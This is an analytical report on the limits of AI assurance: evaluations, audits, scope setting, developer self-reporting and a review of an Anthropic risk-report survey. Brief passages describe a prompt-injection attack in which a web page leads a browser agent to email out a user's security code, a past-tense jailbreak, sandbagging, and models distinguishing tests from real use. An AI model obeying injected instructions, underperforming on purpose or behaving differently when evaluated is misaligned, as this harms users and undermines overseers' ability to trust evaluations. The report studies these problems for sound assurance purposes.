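# Limits of current AI assurance in practice

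## What AI assurance is and what it is meant to show

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence for a stated claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system, so that other people, who usually had no part in building it, can decide whether to rely on it. For example, a hospital considering software for reading X-rays cannot tell from a sales demonstration how often the software will miss a tumour, and the seller has an incentive to present it favourably. Tests, audits, certificates and monitoring are all ways of giving the hospital better evidence.

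Definitions of AI assurance vary because the field is young. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy AI systems are. Communication matters because a test result that the developer keeps private can't assure anyone else. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, uses a wider definition that covers services, organisations and professionals as well as products. This breadth can mislead a buyer, because a supplier may hold a genuine certificate for its management procedures and still sell a model that doesn't work. It therefore helps to check exactly what has been assured.

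### Assurance, audit and the neighbouring terms

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from business accounting between "audit" and "assurance", terms that many people use interchangeably. An auditor checks a firm's statements and records against what the firm actually did. An assurer does this too, but also examines the processes behind the records by asking employees for their views, watching how the organisation behaves and looking at its quality controls.

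The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, applies this to AI and distinguishes assurance from auditing in three ways. Audits examine what a system produces, while assurance also examines how people designed, built and deployed it. Assurance runs through the system's whole life, starting with whether anyone needs the system, whereas audits mostly come after deployment. Audits look for faults and breaches of rules, while in assurance the assurer works more constructively with the organisation to reduce risks. Auditing is therefore one large part of assurance.

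One of the team's two trials illustrates what attention to process can reveal. They interviewed four employees at a large private firm about a tool for tagging business documents. A manager traced the project to pressure from the business to show that it was doing something with AI, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing and the firm never deployed it, but measuring its tagging accuracy would not have revealed why.

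Both trials, however, relied on interviews. The team did not collect the data, performance records or documentation needed to judge outcomes, so they tested only half of their definition. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored part of the research. An assurer who helps to repair a system and then judges it is also partly judging their own work. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the whole activity, including the process. It is more useful to define an audit narrowly, as a check of a system or organisation against set criteria that ends in a reported conclusion.

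An evaluation is narrower still. It is a test, or a set of tests, that measures what a system can do or how it behaves. Its result does not include a judgment about whether anyone should rely on the system. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule.

In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and deliberately try to provoke failures. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a red team can adapt its attacks to the system being tested. But in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that a red team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low. The findings depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they get. A red team can prove that a failure is possible, but its results give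 little idea of how often ordinary users will encounter it.

Certification is a formal statement that a product, process or person meets a standard. Accreditation is a check on the certifier. In Britain, a national body called UKAS assesses whether organisations can certify, test or inspect competently and impartially. In September 2025 the UK government noted that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. A certificate also records a judgement made on one date, so it can become outdated because AI products change often.

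A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular application in a particular setting. The method comes from safety-critical engineering, and according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the document should evolve with the system from the start of development until the system is retired. Its top-level claim can be absolute or relative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the absolute example that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents within approved company environments, and the relative example that it is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant misuse tests. The relative claim is easier to support, but it gives less assurance if the previous version was unsafe. Unlike the other forms of assurance, a safety case requires its writer to set out all the reasoning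 from evidence to conclusion.

### The chain from claim to decision

That route has four links: a precise claim, evidence, an inference from the evidence to real use, and a decision. The thinking behind it comes from educational and psychological testing, where many researchers treat validity as a property of what someone concludes from a score and not of the test itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this view to AI benchmarks with a short formula:

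$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ is the measurement of a set of models $F$, $I$ is the conclusion someone wants to draw, and $A$ is the set of extra assumptions it needs. Even the modest conclusion that a model will do about as well on new cases of the same kind rests on three assumptions, or weaker versions of them. The test data must be independent of the model, so that, for instance, no test question appears in its training data. The test cases must be a random sample of the cases of interest, and there must be enough of them.

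Any more ambitious conclusion needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions it needs, looking for evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports, a step that a seller has little desire to take.

Suppose a retailer wants a customer-service chatbot. The supplier claims that version 3.1, connected to the retailer's returns policy, gives wrong answers to at most 1% of the refund questions that the retailer's customers ask in English. The supplier tests it on a random sample of 2,000 such questions from the retailer's records and counts 10 wrong answers, or 0.5%, which supports the claim. The retailer then puts the chatbot on its website for refund questions only, with staff on hand.

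If the supplier instead promised only "accurate answers for customer service", the test would be just as good and would match real refund questions just as well, but nobody could tell whether the promise covered delivery complaints, questions in Spanish or next month's version. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) is about AI that acts through a physical body, but its list of what a claim should specify also applies to chatbots. The list includes the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk. The evidence should also come with a note of which changes require a new check.

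Even when a claim is precise, the evidence for it can be wrong. The supplier may have used another AI model as the grader (the person or system that decides whether an answer is wrong). If that model passed any reply that sounded like the returns policy, it could have counted 10 errors where a careful human reader would have counted 60. Sellers of legal-research software made a cruder mistake. They advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) based on how they had built them. Researchers later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries, as Reynolds (2026) recounts in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*.

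Even if the marking is right, the test result can be a poor guide to how the chatbot performs with customers. The supplier's staff might have written the 2,000 questions in full sentences, asking one thing at a time, while customers leave out the order date and dispute the answers. Or the retailer might ask the supplier, after the test, to make the chatbot friendlier. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as agreeing with a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The 0.5% measured before the change may therefore not apply to the friendlier chatbot.

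The retailer must still decide how to use the chatbot. At 100,000 refund questions a month, an error rate of 0.5% means about 500 wrong answers, so the evidence doesn't support dismissing the staff who would have corrected them. It also doesn't support letting the chatbot pay out refunds by itself, because the claim was only about answers and nobody tested payments.

Reynolds's main point is that checking each step of an argument separately is still not quite enough. An argument is only as strong as its weakest step, but somebody first has to establish that the steps can be combined, because having good grounds for each of two inferences does not amount to having good grounds for making one after the other.

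For example, suppose that staff will review the chatbot's answers before customers see them, and that staff in the retailer's own trial caught nine errors out of ten. The retailer can't simply multiply the chatbot's error rate by the share of errors staff missed and conclude that only 0.05% of answers will reach customers with errors. The staff in the trial were checking an older chatbot with clumsier mistakes, and nobody has shown that they would catch the new one's. Both studies are sound, but they don't support the combined figure. This mistake is easy to make because the developer holds one part of the evidence and the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, holds another. For deployed systems, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) recommends asking which claim each figure supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions.

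### Who asks for assurance, and who supplies it

Most organisations buy AI rather than build it, so much of the demand for assurance comes through purchasing. techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), reports that procurement teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual matter, that investors require assurance evidence before committing money, and that insurers consider assurance when deciding on cover. techUK is a trade body with an interest in a growing market, and it gives no figures for how common these practices are.

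Lawmakers and governments also ask for assurance. California has a transparency law for frontier AI (the most capable models), SB 53, which Ziosi and colleagues (2026) examine in *Trust but Verify*. New York City has a law on bias audits of hiring tools. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under a White House accord.

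Members of the public, such as patients and job applicants, have a great deal at stake but seldom see the evidence, so they have to rely on who vouched for it. The UK government accepts that, for the public, the assuring organisation matters as much as the process. All these parties face different decisions, so evidence that is good enough for one may not be good enough for another. An insurer can accept a known rate of errors because it can charge for the risk, which a patient can't do.

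Assurance is first-party when the developer or deployer does it and third-party when an outside body does. The UK government estimated that the British AI assurance market had over 524 companies and was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but third-party firms were a relatively small part of it. Public bodies also test models. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI website, counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or something similar. It also lists voluntary testing agreements that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

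### The evaluation gap

The central problem for all of them is that performance on pre-release tests, as Bengio and colleagues write, "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They call this the "evaluation gap" and trace it to three weaknesses in current testing.

Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. When the questions are multiple-choice, for example, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. In some experiments, models have instead done worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Both problems affect the evidence itself, before anyone draws conclusions from it.

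Scores can also be accurate but not carry over to real users, as in the study of warm-sounding models. In medicine, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses in a study of more than 300,000 real interactions. Bengio and colleagues give no rate for those responses, so the example shows that the failures happened but not that they were common. They also take the warmth study to imply that some harms surface only in deployment. That seems a little strong, because the researchers found those errors by experiment, which shows that a test can catch such faults if somebody thinks to look for them.

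The remaining weakness is that nobody can anticipate every case. A general-purpose system has more possible uses than any test can cover, and small changes to a request can change the result. For example, researchers have got past models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Bengio and colleagues put no number on the gap, and a single number seems unlikely to exist because the gap's size depends on the claim and the setting. Their evidence stops at the end of 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, but better models do not obviously narrow the gap. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, which makes a clean test result harder to trust.

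This report follows the steps of assurance in order, for readers who carry it out or decide how far to rely on it. The first step is to define which systems, uses and harms the assurer will examine. The next is to review the developer's own reports and what their test results prove. Systems then need testing where they are used, such as in a hospital or a public office. General-purpose models and agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) need testing in conditions as close to real work as testers can make them. The assurer's access, independence and competence also need checking, and the work continues after release as the system changes and somebody has to act on the findings. The report then traces these steps through New York City's audits of hiring tools before considering how far to rely on AI assurance today.

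## Setting the scope: which systems, uses and harms are examined

The scope of an assurance job is what the assurer examines. Someone has to set it before testing starts, because a refund chatbot, the language model inside it and the company that sells it are different things to assure, and a buyer may learn little about one from good evidence about another. Coverage, the share of systems, uses, users and harms within the scope, can be much smaller than a report's title suggests. The party being examined often has a say in the scope. A supplier can choose which product to submit for a certificate, and in New York City employers decide for themselves whether the law on hiring tools covers them.

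### The model, the product or the organisation

The narrowest scope is the model alone. Testers usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests directly to the model and record the replies. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat thousands of times with the same settings. One test can also inform many buyers, because a large number of products are built on a few models.

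Another reason to test a model without the product around it is to find out the worst the model could do. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests of whether the company's models could run a political influence campaign by themselves. With safeguards and training in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw capability, two models completed more than half the tasks. Both results are useful, but a buyer who confused them would be badly misled.

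A test of the bare model leaves out everything the company adds around it, such as standing instructions (the "system prompt"), filters, web search, tools and on-screen notices. A test of the product includes all this, so it comes closest to what users get, but its result holds for only one configuration. For example, HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own office agents, requires a person to approve an agent's actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. A test with approval switched on is little evidence of how an agent will behave for a customer who has switched it off. Companies can also change a product without changing its name, so a result may not apply to later versions.

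If the scope is the organisation, the assurer examines its procedures for controlling access to customer data, approving releases and handling complaints. This evidence can remain valid when the model changes, because the same procedures will govern the next version. It also covers things that no test of outputs could show, such as whether anyone would act on a report of harm. But it doesn't cover how the product behaves, which for AI agents is usually the part with the least public evidence.

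### Why tests of a model do not cover an agent built on it

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that could plan, choose tools and make changes on a computer with little supervision, and that had either a large public following or a major company behind them. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, including eight about safety and social impact. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a colleague checked every entry. The team did no testing of its own. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

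The AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents it examined, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Among the 13 most autonomous agents, its website lists four whose developers disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That number may be too high, since one passage of the paper counts only two agents with a dedicated system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests at release.

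Compliance standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which mostly concern how a company protects data, were far more common. Only five agents had none on record. At least 20 of the 30 therefore had evidence about the organisation but no published internal safety results for the agent.

These figures count only what developers disclose, so a developer may have tested an agent thoroughly and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they could find no public information, and "None" only where they had confirmed that something was absent. A buyer has no test results to rely on unless the developer shares them. The Index leaves out agents made for a single field, such as law, and agents that companies use only internally.

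Sellers of agents can often point to published tests of the underlying model, but the results don't carry over to the agent. In a typical test, someone types a harmful request into a chat and the model refuses. With an agent that operates a web browser, the user might make a harmless request, such as for a summary of a web page, and the page might contain hidden instructions to open the user's email and send a security code to a stranger. The chat test didn't cover instructions that come from a web page, access to an email account, or an agent that acts before anyone reads its output.

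Attacks like this are known as prompt injection. In 2025 security researchers showed that text on a malicious page could act as a command to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, and that specially written web addresses could extract data from connected services. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no third-party testing.

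Some researchers argue that the behaviour that matters most for safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model's abilities. Model tests are still worth reading because a bad result is a warning about every agent built on that model, though a good result does not show that any of them is safe.

It's often unclear who should test the assembled agent. With Breeze, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform and the business customer sets up the agent. The customer can't inspect the model, and HubSpot doesn't know in advance every way the agent will be used. Testing tends to fall to the customer, as the deployer, because it is usually the only party that sees the whole agent at work, though it may have the least testing experience.

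### Which harms count

A test can cover the right system and still look for only some of the harms. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They looked for evaluations in seven categories:

- bias, stereotypes and other harmful representations of groups
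- sensitive content
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs and emissions
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- the labour of preparing data and moderating content

Each report received a score from 0 to 3 in each category. A 0 meant the developer reported no evaluation, and a 1 meant a vague mention, such as "We check for X". A 2 meant a concrete result with too little detail about the method, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand the result in context. The criteria for environmental and financial costs differed slightly because these involve resource use rather than test scores.

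In the 2025 version of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, first-party release reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations 2.62. That version compared the release reports with 183 sources published later, most of them by outsiders. The later version of the study uses 248 third-party sources and also finds that outsiders cover bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly than developers do.

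The gap in scores probably exaggerates the difference in effort. A release report scored 0 for every category it skipped, but the team found outside papers by searching for these same categories and kept only peer-reviewed ones. An outside paper that ignored bias would not have lowered the average for bias. The scale also measures how well someone reported a test, not how well the model did, so a developer could earn a 3 by carefully documenting a very biased model.

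Some developers report less than they used to. Meta's reporting on bias scored 3 for Llama 2 in 2023 but 1 for Llama 4, although its environmental reporting stayed detailed. Across developers, environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. An interviewee from a for-profit developer said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies did not want to look bad.

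Outside testers can't fill all these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can check its answers for bias, but only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, who labelled it and moderated content, what training cost and what infrastructure it used. Only 12% of first-party reports covered labour, and outsiders published almost nothing about it. According to one developer, companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A buyer who wants this information should therefore make its disclosure a condition of the contract, because a later audit of the model's outputs won't reveal it.

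Reuel and colleagues examined models only before they were put to a particular use. A test at that stage might show that a model associates engineering with men, but it can't show whether an employer using the model goes on to hire fewer women.

### Which users, languages and versions

An average over all users can hide failures in small groups, so the scope should name the groups that matter, including language groups, which are easy to overlook. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six AI models on questions about voting in ten US states. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions and five with a false or misleading premise, and asked them all in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. On the misleading questions there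 was little difference between the languages, so a test using only those questions would have missed the gap.

The scope of a test also depends on what counts as a failure. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents a separate test, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, that included four Spanish questions in three states. The platforms gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A test that counted only wrong answers would have left out these cases, although a voter who gets no answer is also badly served.

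The scope also needs to specify model versions. De la Fuente and her colleagues name each model they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and say they used the free default versions in June 2026. Their results don't cover subscribers who use stronger models, and they warn that developers might change how their products handle election questions closer to the vote.

### How a dispute over configuration arises

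Gardner's test also led to an argument about what it had tested. The firm Dewey Digital ran it, using popular searches from Google's autocomplete word for word. By late October 2026 it had collected 151,872 answers from seven platforms. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. By Gardner's count, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

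NPR covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

The weight Anthropic's objection deserves depends on which safeguards were missing. In April the company had described three relevant features of Claude.ai, its consumer website. One was standing instructions about political neutrality, which would not correct a wrong registration deadline. Another was a banner that sends people to a nonpartisan voting resource, which could help a voter who saw it. But the wrong answer would still be on the screen, and a grader marking the text would still count it as an error.

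The remaining feature was web search, and a test of current voting rules would be seriously flawed without it. In Anthropic's own tests, with more than 600 questions about the midterms, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time, though these rates don't measure accuracy. The answers in Gardner's test contained 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer, which suggests that most of the platforms were searching. But Gardner's announcement gives no separate figure for Claude, so it doesn't show whether search was on in the part of the test that Anthropic questioned.

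The nonprofit's reply also needs more detail. "Comparable" could mean that the error rates were nearly identical, or one in three on one interface and one in four on the other, which would be a large difference for voters. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know how many questions the testers asked on each interface, whether they used the same model version on the same dates, and how many answers differed.

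In January 2024, journalists and election officials put 26 questions to five AI models through developer interfaces and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the group had tested Llama 2, a model for developers, while the public would use the Meta AI chatbot. Anthropic said that its election pop-up did not appear through the developer interface. Proof News replied that many companies build apps on these interfaces, so voters may be using the underlying models without knowing it.

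That reply seems right to me as far as it goes.

A test through the developer interface is good evidence about apps built on the model and weaker evidence about the company's own chatbot. An objection to the configuration tested therefore narrows what the result covers but doesn't make it worthless.

De la Fuente and colleagues dealt with the problem by publishing their configuration. They tested with web search on, no earlier conversation, the location set to the relevant state, and default settings. They used developer interfaces for five of the six models and typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand, because Meta offered no comparable interface. They acknowledge that this makes Meta's results not directly comparable with the rest, and that the other five may have lacked safeguards that consumers get. Readers can't tell from this how large the difference is, but they can see the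 limitation without a company having to point it out.

Testers can go further with little extra work. Before the test, they can send the developer the planned configuration and ask for written confirmation of which safeguards will be active. They should withhold the questions so that nobody can tune the product to them. During the test, they can submit a random subset of questions through both interfaces on the same day, and log the model version and any web search with each answer. They should report the results for each interface separately.

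### A scope statement to ask for

Anyone relying on an assurance report can ask for a scope statement like the one below. In this invented example, a state election office is deciding whether its website should link to a company's chatbot. The entry on what the test leaves out deserves as much attention as the claim, because it shows where the office would have no evidence.

| Field | Example entry |
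|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to link to the chatbot from the election office's website before the next general election |
| Claim | In each language, at most 1% of answers would make a voter miss a deadline, go to the wrong place or skip a required step |
| Level examined | The product as voters use it, not the bare model or the company's procedures |
| Version and dates | Free tier, model version 4.2, 1–14 September |
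| Interface and settings | Public website, new account, no chat history, location set within the state |
| Tools and safeguards | Web search, standing instructions and election banner all active; developer confirmed this in writing on 28 August |
| Users and languages | Voters living in the state who ask in English or Spanish |
| Uses | Questions about registration, identification, postal voting, polling places and dates, with up to two follow-ups |
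| Evidence | 3,000 questions in each language, drawn at random from the office's enquiry records |
| Grading | Two election officials mark the text of each answer against state law; the banner does not cancel an error; refusals count separately |
| Interface check | 300 of the questions also go through the developer interface on the same day, with separate results |
| Left out | Questions about candidates, political bias, privacy, environmental cost, other languages, the paid tier, voice mode and outside apps built on the model |
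| Who set the scope | The election office; the developer saw the configuration but not the questions |
| When to test again | After any change to the model, standing instructions, web search or state voting rules |

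## Checking what developers report about themselves

Once the scope is settled, an assurer usually starts by reading what the developer has published. For a large general-purpose model, this means the system card, sometimes with a separate report on severe risks. The developer wrote these documents, chose which tests to include and usually ran the tests.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. A small number of outside organisations did the rest, and the same ones recur across developers. Some of them take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate, and much of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

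The 68% figure gives every evaluation equal weight, whether it was a quick automated test or a month of expert work. It also covers only the evaluations that developers chose to cite, so it leaves out critical outside studies they ignored.

The imbalance has practical causes. Before release, only the developer has the model and can switch off its safeguards to see what it is capable of. Outsiders take part on the developer's terms. For example, OpenAI's safety framework provides for third-party testing "when available and feasible" if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI 25% for third-party replication, because OpenAI explicitly commits to having its tests repeated only if its own safety advisers ask for a deeper assessment.

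### How a true report can mislead

A developer can mislead readers without writing anything false. It can run or publish only the tests that are likely to go well. It can publish a score without the method, so nobody can tell how hard the test was. It can draw a stronger conclusion than its data support. It can also avoid saying which result would have changed its verdict, so almost any result will seem to support it. A tight release date can cause these problems even without bad intent.

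Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked for gaps of this kind in the system cards of three models from spring 2025. They used STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under STREAM, developers should report, for example, how many questions a test has, how the answers were graded, which safeguards were active and how human experts score. For most tests, two analysts separately marked the card against each criterion, and all three authors then settled any disagreements. The companies could object before the team finalised the marks.

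| What the system card reported | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 on any test | At most 5 of 19 on any test |
| Confidence intervals for the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human scores for the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sample question | No | No | No |
| Full details of how testers drew out the model's best performance | No | No | No |
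| A concrete result that would overturn the conclusion | No | No | No |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one card, so the developers could improve a good deal just by copying each other. No card met the other seven, which include the last three in the table.

Two examples show how much an omission can matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and his colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the virology test.)

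OpenAI's card reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on that virology test, which asks a model to find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a format with one correct option per question. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran both models in a harder format where they had to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real gain. OpenAI stated the format truthfully, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out. But the card did not warn that the format might be too easy to separate the two models.

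STREAM did not exist when the developers wrote these cards, and McCaslin helped create it, so the comparison is partly a test of the standard by one of its designers. Reed and colleagues also picked cards that were among the most detailed of their time. Other developers' reporting was probably worse, and some had published no report for their main model.

A broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their models after release. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. They averaged 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

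Changes to the index account for part of the fall in the average score. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators and set a higher bar for several of them. The team also added four companies that all scored 32 or less, and without them the 2025 average would be about 49. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, compared with 74% the year before.

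The findings about evaluations are the most useful to an assurer. Companies tend to disclose evaluation results, but often with too little detail about the methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a model was trained on the answers.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

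To find out whether a developer's conclusion follows from its evidence, someone has to go through the argument line by line, preferably with the underlying documents. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, did this in spring 2026 for one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February.

The section was about the danger that AI might automate research and development, especially research on AI itself, and so speed up progress in ways that upset the balance of power or cause people to lose control. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 "very low", because it judged the model far from able to do all the work involved.

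Anthropic's tests no longer gave this judgment much support. On one internal set of AI research tasks, Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks. On another, Anthropic had set a "rule-out" threshold of 0.6, below which a model could not be the equal of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could no longer rule out that the model was as good as an entry-level researcher, though it didn't prove that it was. Anthropic published the score and kept its verdict, which shows that a threshold achieves little unless the developer has also said what happens when a model crosses it.

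The assessment then relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff. They considered whether there was a more than 50% chance that, within three months, better tools and supporting software could make Claude Opus 4.6 a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and details of what happened after staff answered them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 participants at first chose something other than the lowest-risk answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant. Four then put the chance below 50%, but the fifth never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different",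 yet it counted the missing response as a negative one in its summary. METR thought an accurate summary would have said that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one did not directly answer.

One response out of 16 makes little difference to the result. The answer options were a more serious problem, because the lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. Anthropic could therefore have reported the same finding if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low.

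METR also found several features of the survey that could have pushed answers towards low risk:

- Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that it put strong pressure on them, but saw only summaries of the conversations.
- The survey's title and opening line told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model reached ASL-4, a higher level in Anthropic's safety policy.
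- The table with the key question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR doubted that staff could judge well how AI affects their work, because its own trials with software developers had made it sceptical of such estimates.

Even a perfect survey would not have fully supported Anthropic's argument. A model that ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. Anthropic had also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields, such as weapons research, without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

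METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based this view largely on evidence from outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and months of public use had produced no credible account of the model automating a dangerous field. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and wrote that on this evidence alone it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. It also published an updated review based on corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

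Inadequate evidence is a problem even when the conclusion is right, because a reader who accepted Anthropic's reasoning for Opus 4.6 would have had no reason to reject the same reasoning for a later model that was dangerous. METR suggested some easy fixes, such as an answer option for a chance below 1%, neutral wording and a larger sample.

### What the public text could not reveal

An attentive outsider could have found some of these problems without METR's help. The risk report gave the sample size, the 50% bar and the score of 0.613. The system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed the five different answers and the follow-up, although someone who read only the risk report would have missed them. The inference from "cannot fully automate research" to "very low risk" was also public, so anyone could have questioned it.

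Outsiders who read only the risk report could not have known that one of the five staff surveyed never gave a direct answer, that the lowest option on the survey was "<50%", or what the survey's title and headings were. The survey also asked staff about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, but the report left out that word, so staff appeared to have ruled out slightly more than they had. METR learned all this from the survey questions and its correspondence with Anthropic.

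When a conclusion rests on a survey or expert judgment, it makes sense to ask for the questionnaire and the original answers before asking for a longer explanation. They are short, and most can be shared without revealing anything about how the model works. METR had this access because Anthropic agreed to the review. The agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but it didn't.

### Disclosure duties under California's SB 53

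A regulator can make disclosure compulsory. SB 53, California's transparency law, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report whenever they release a new model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The law still leaves most of the evidence in developers' hands. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Trust but Verify*. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so legislators trust them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and give government bodies powers to verify their claims. Legislators divide responsibility this way because detailed rules written now may turn out to be bad and hard to remove, but waiting could leave the public exposed. Disclosure is meant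 to produce the evidence for better rules later.

The value of a developer's report about itself depends on whether anyone verifies it. Singer and colleagues write that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. An official with only Anthropic's published report would have been no more able than any other reader to discover the missing survey response. Finding it would have required the power to demand the survey records and the staff to go through them.

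Illinois goes further than California with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Because the audit checks compliance, it should catch a company that ignores its own framework but may miss one that faithfully follows a weak framework.

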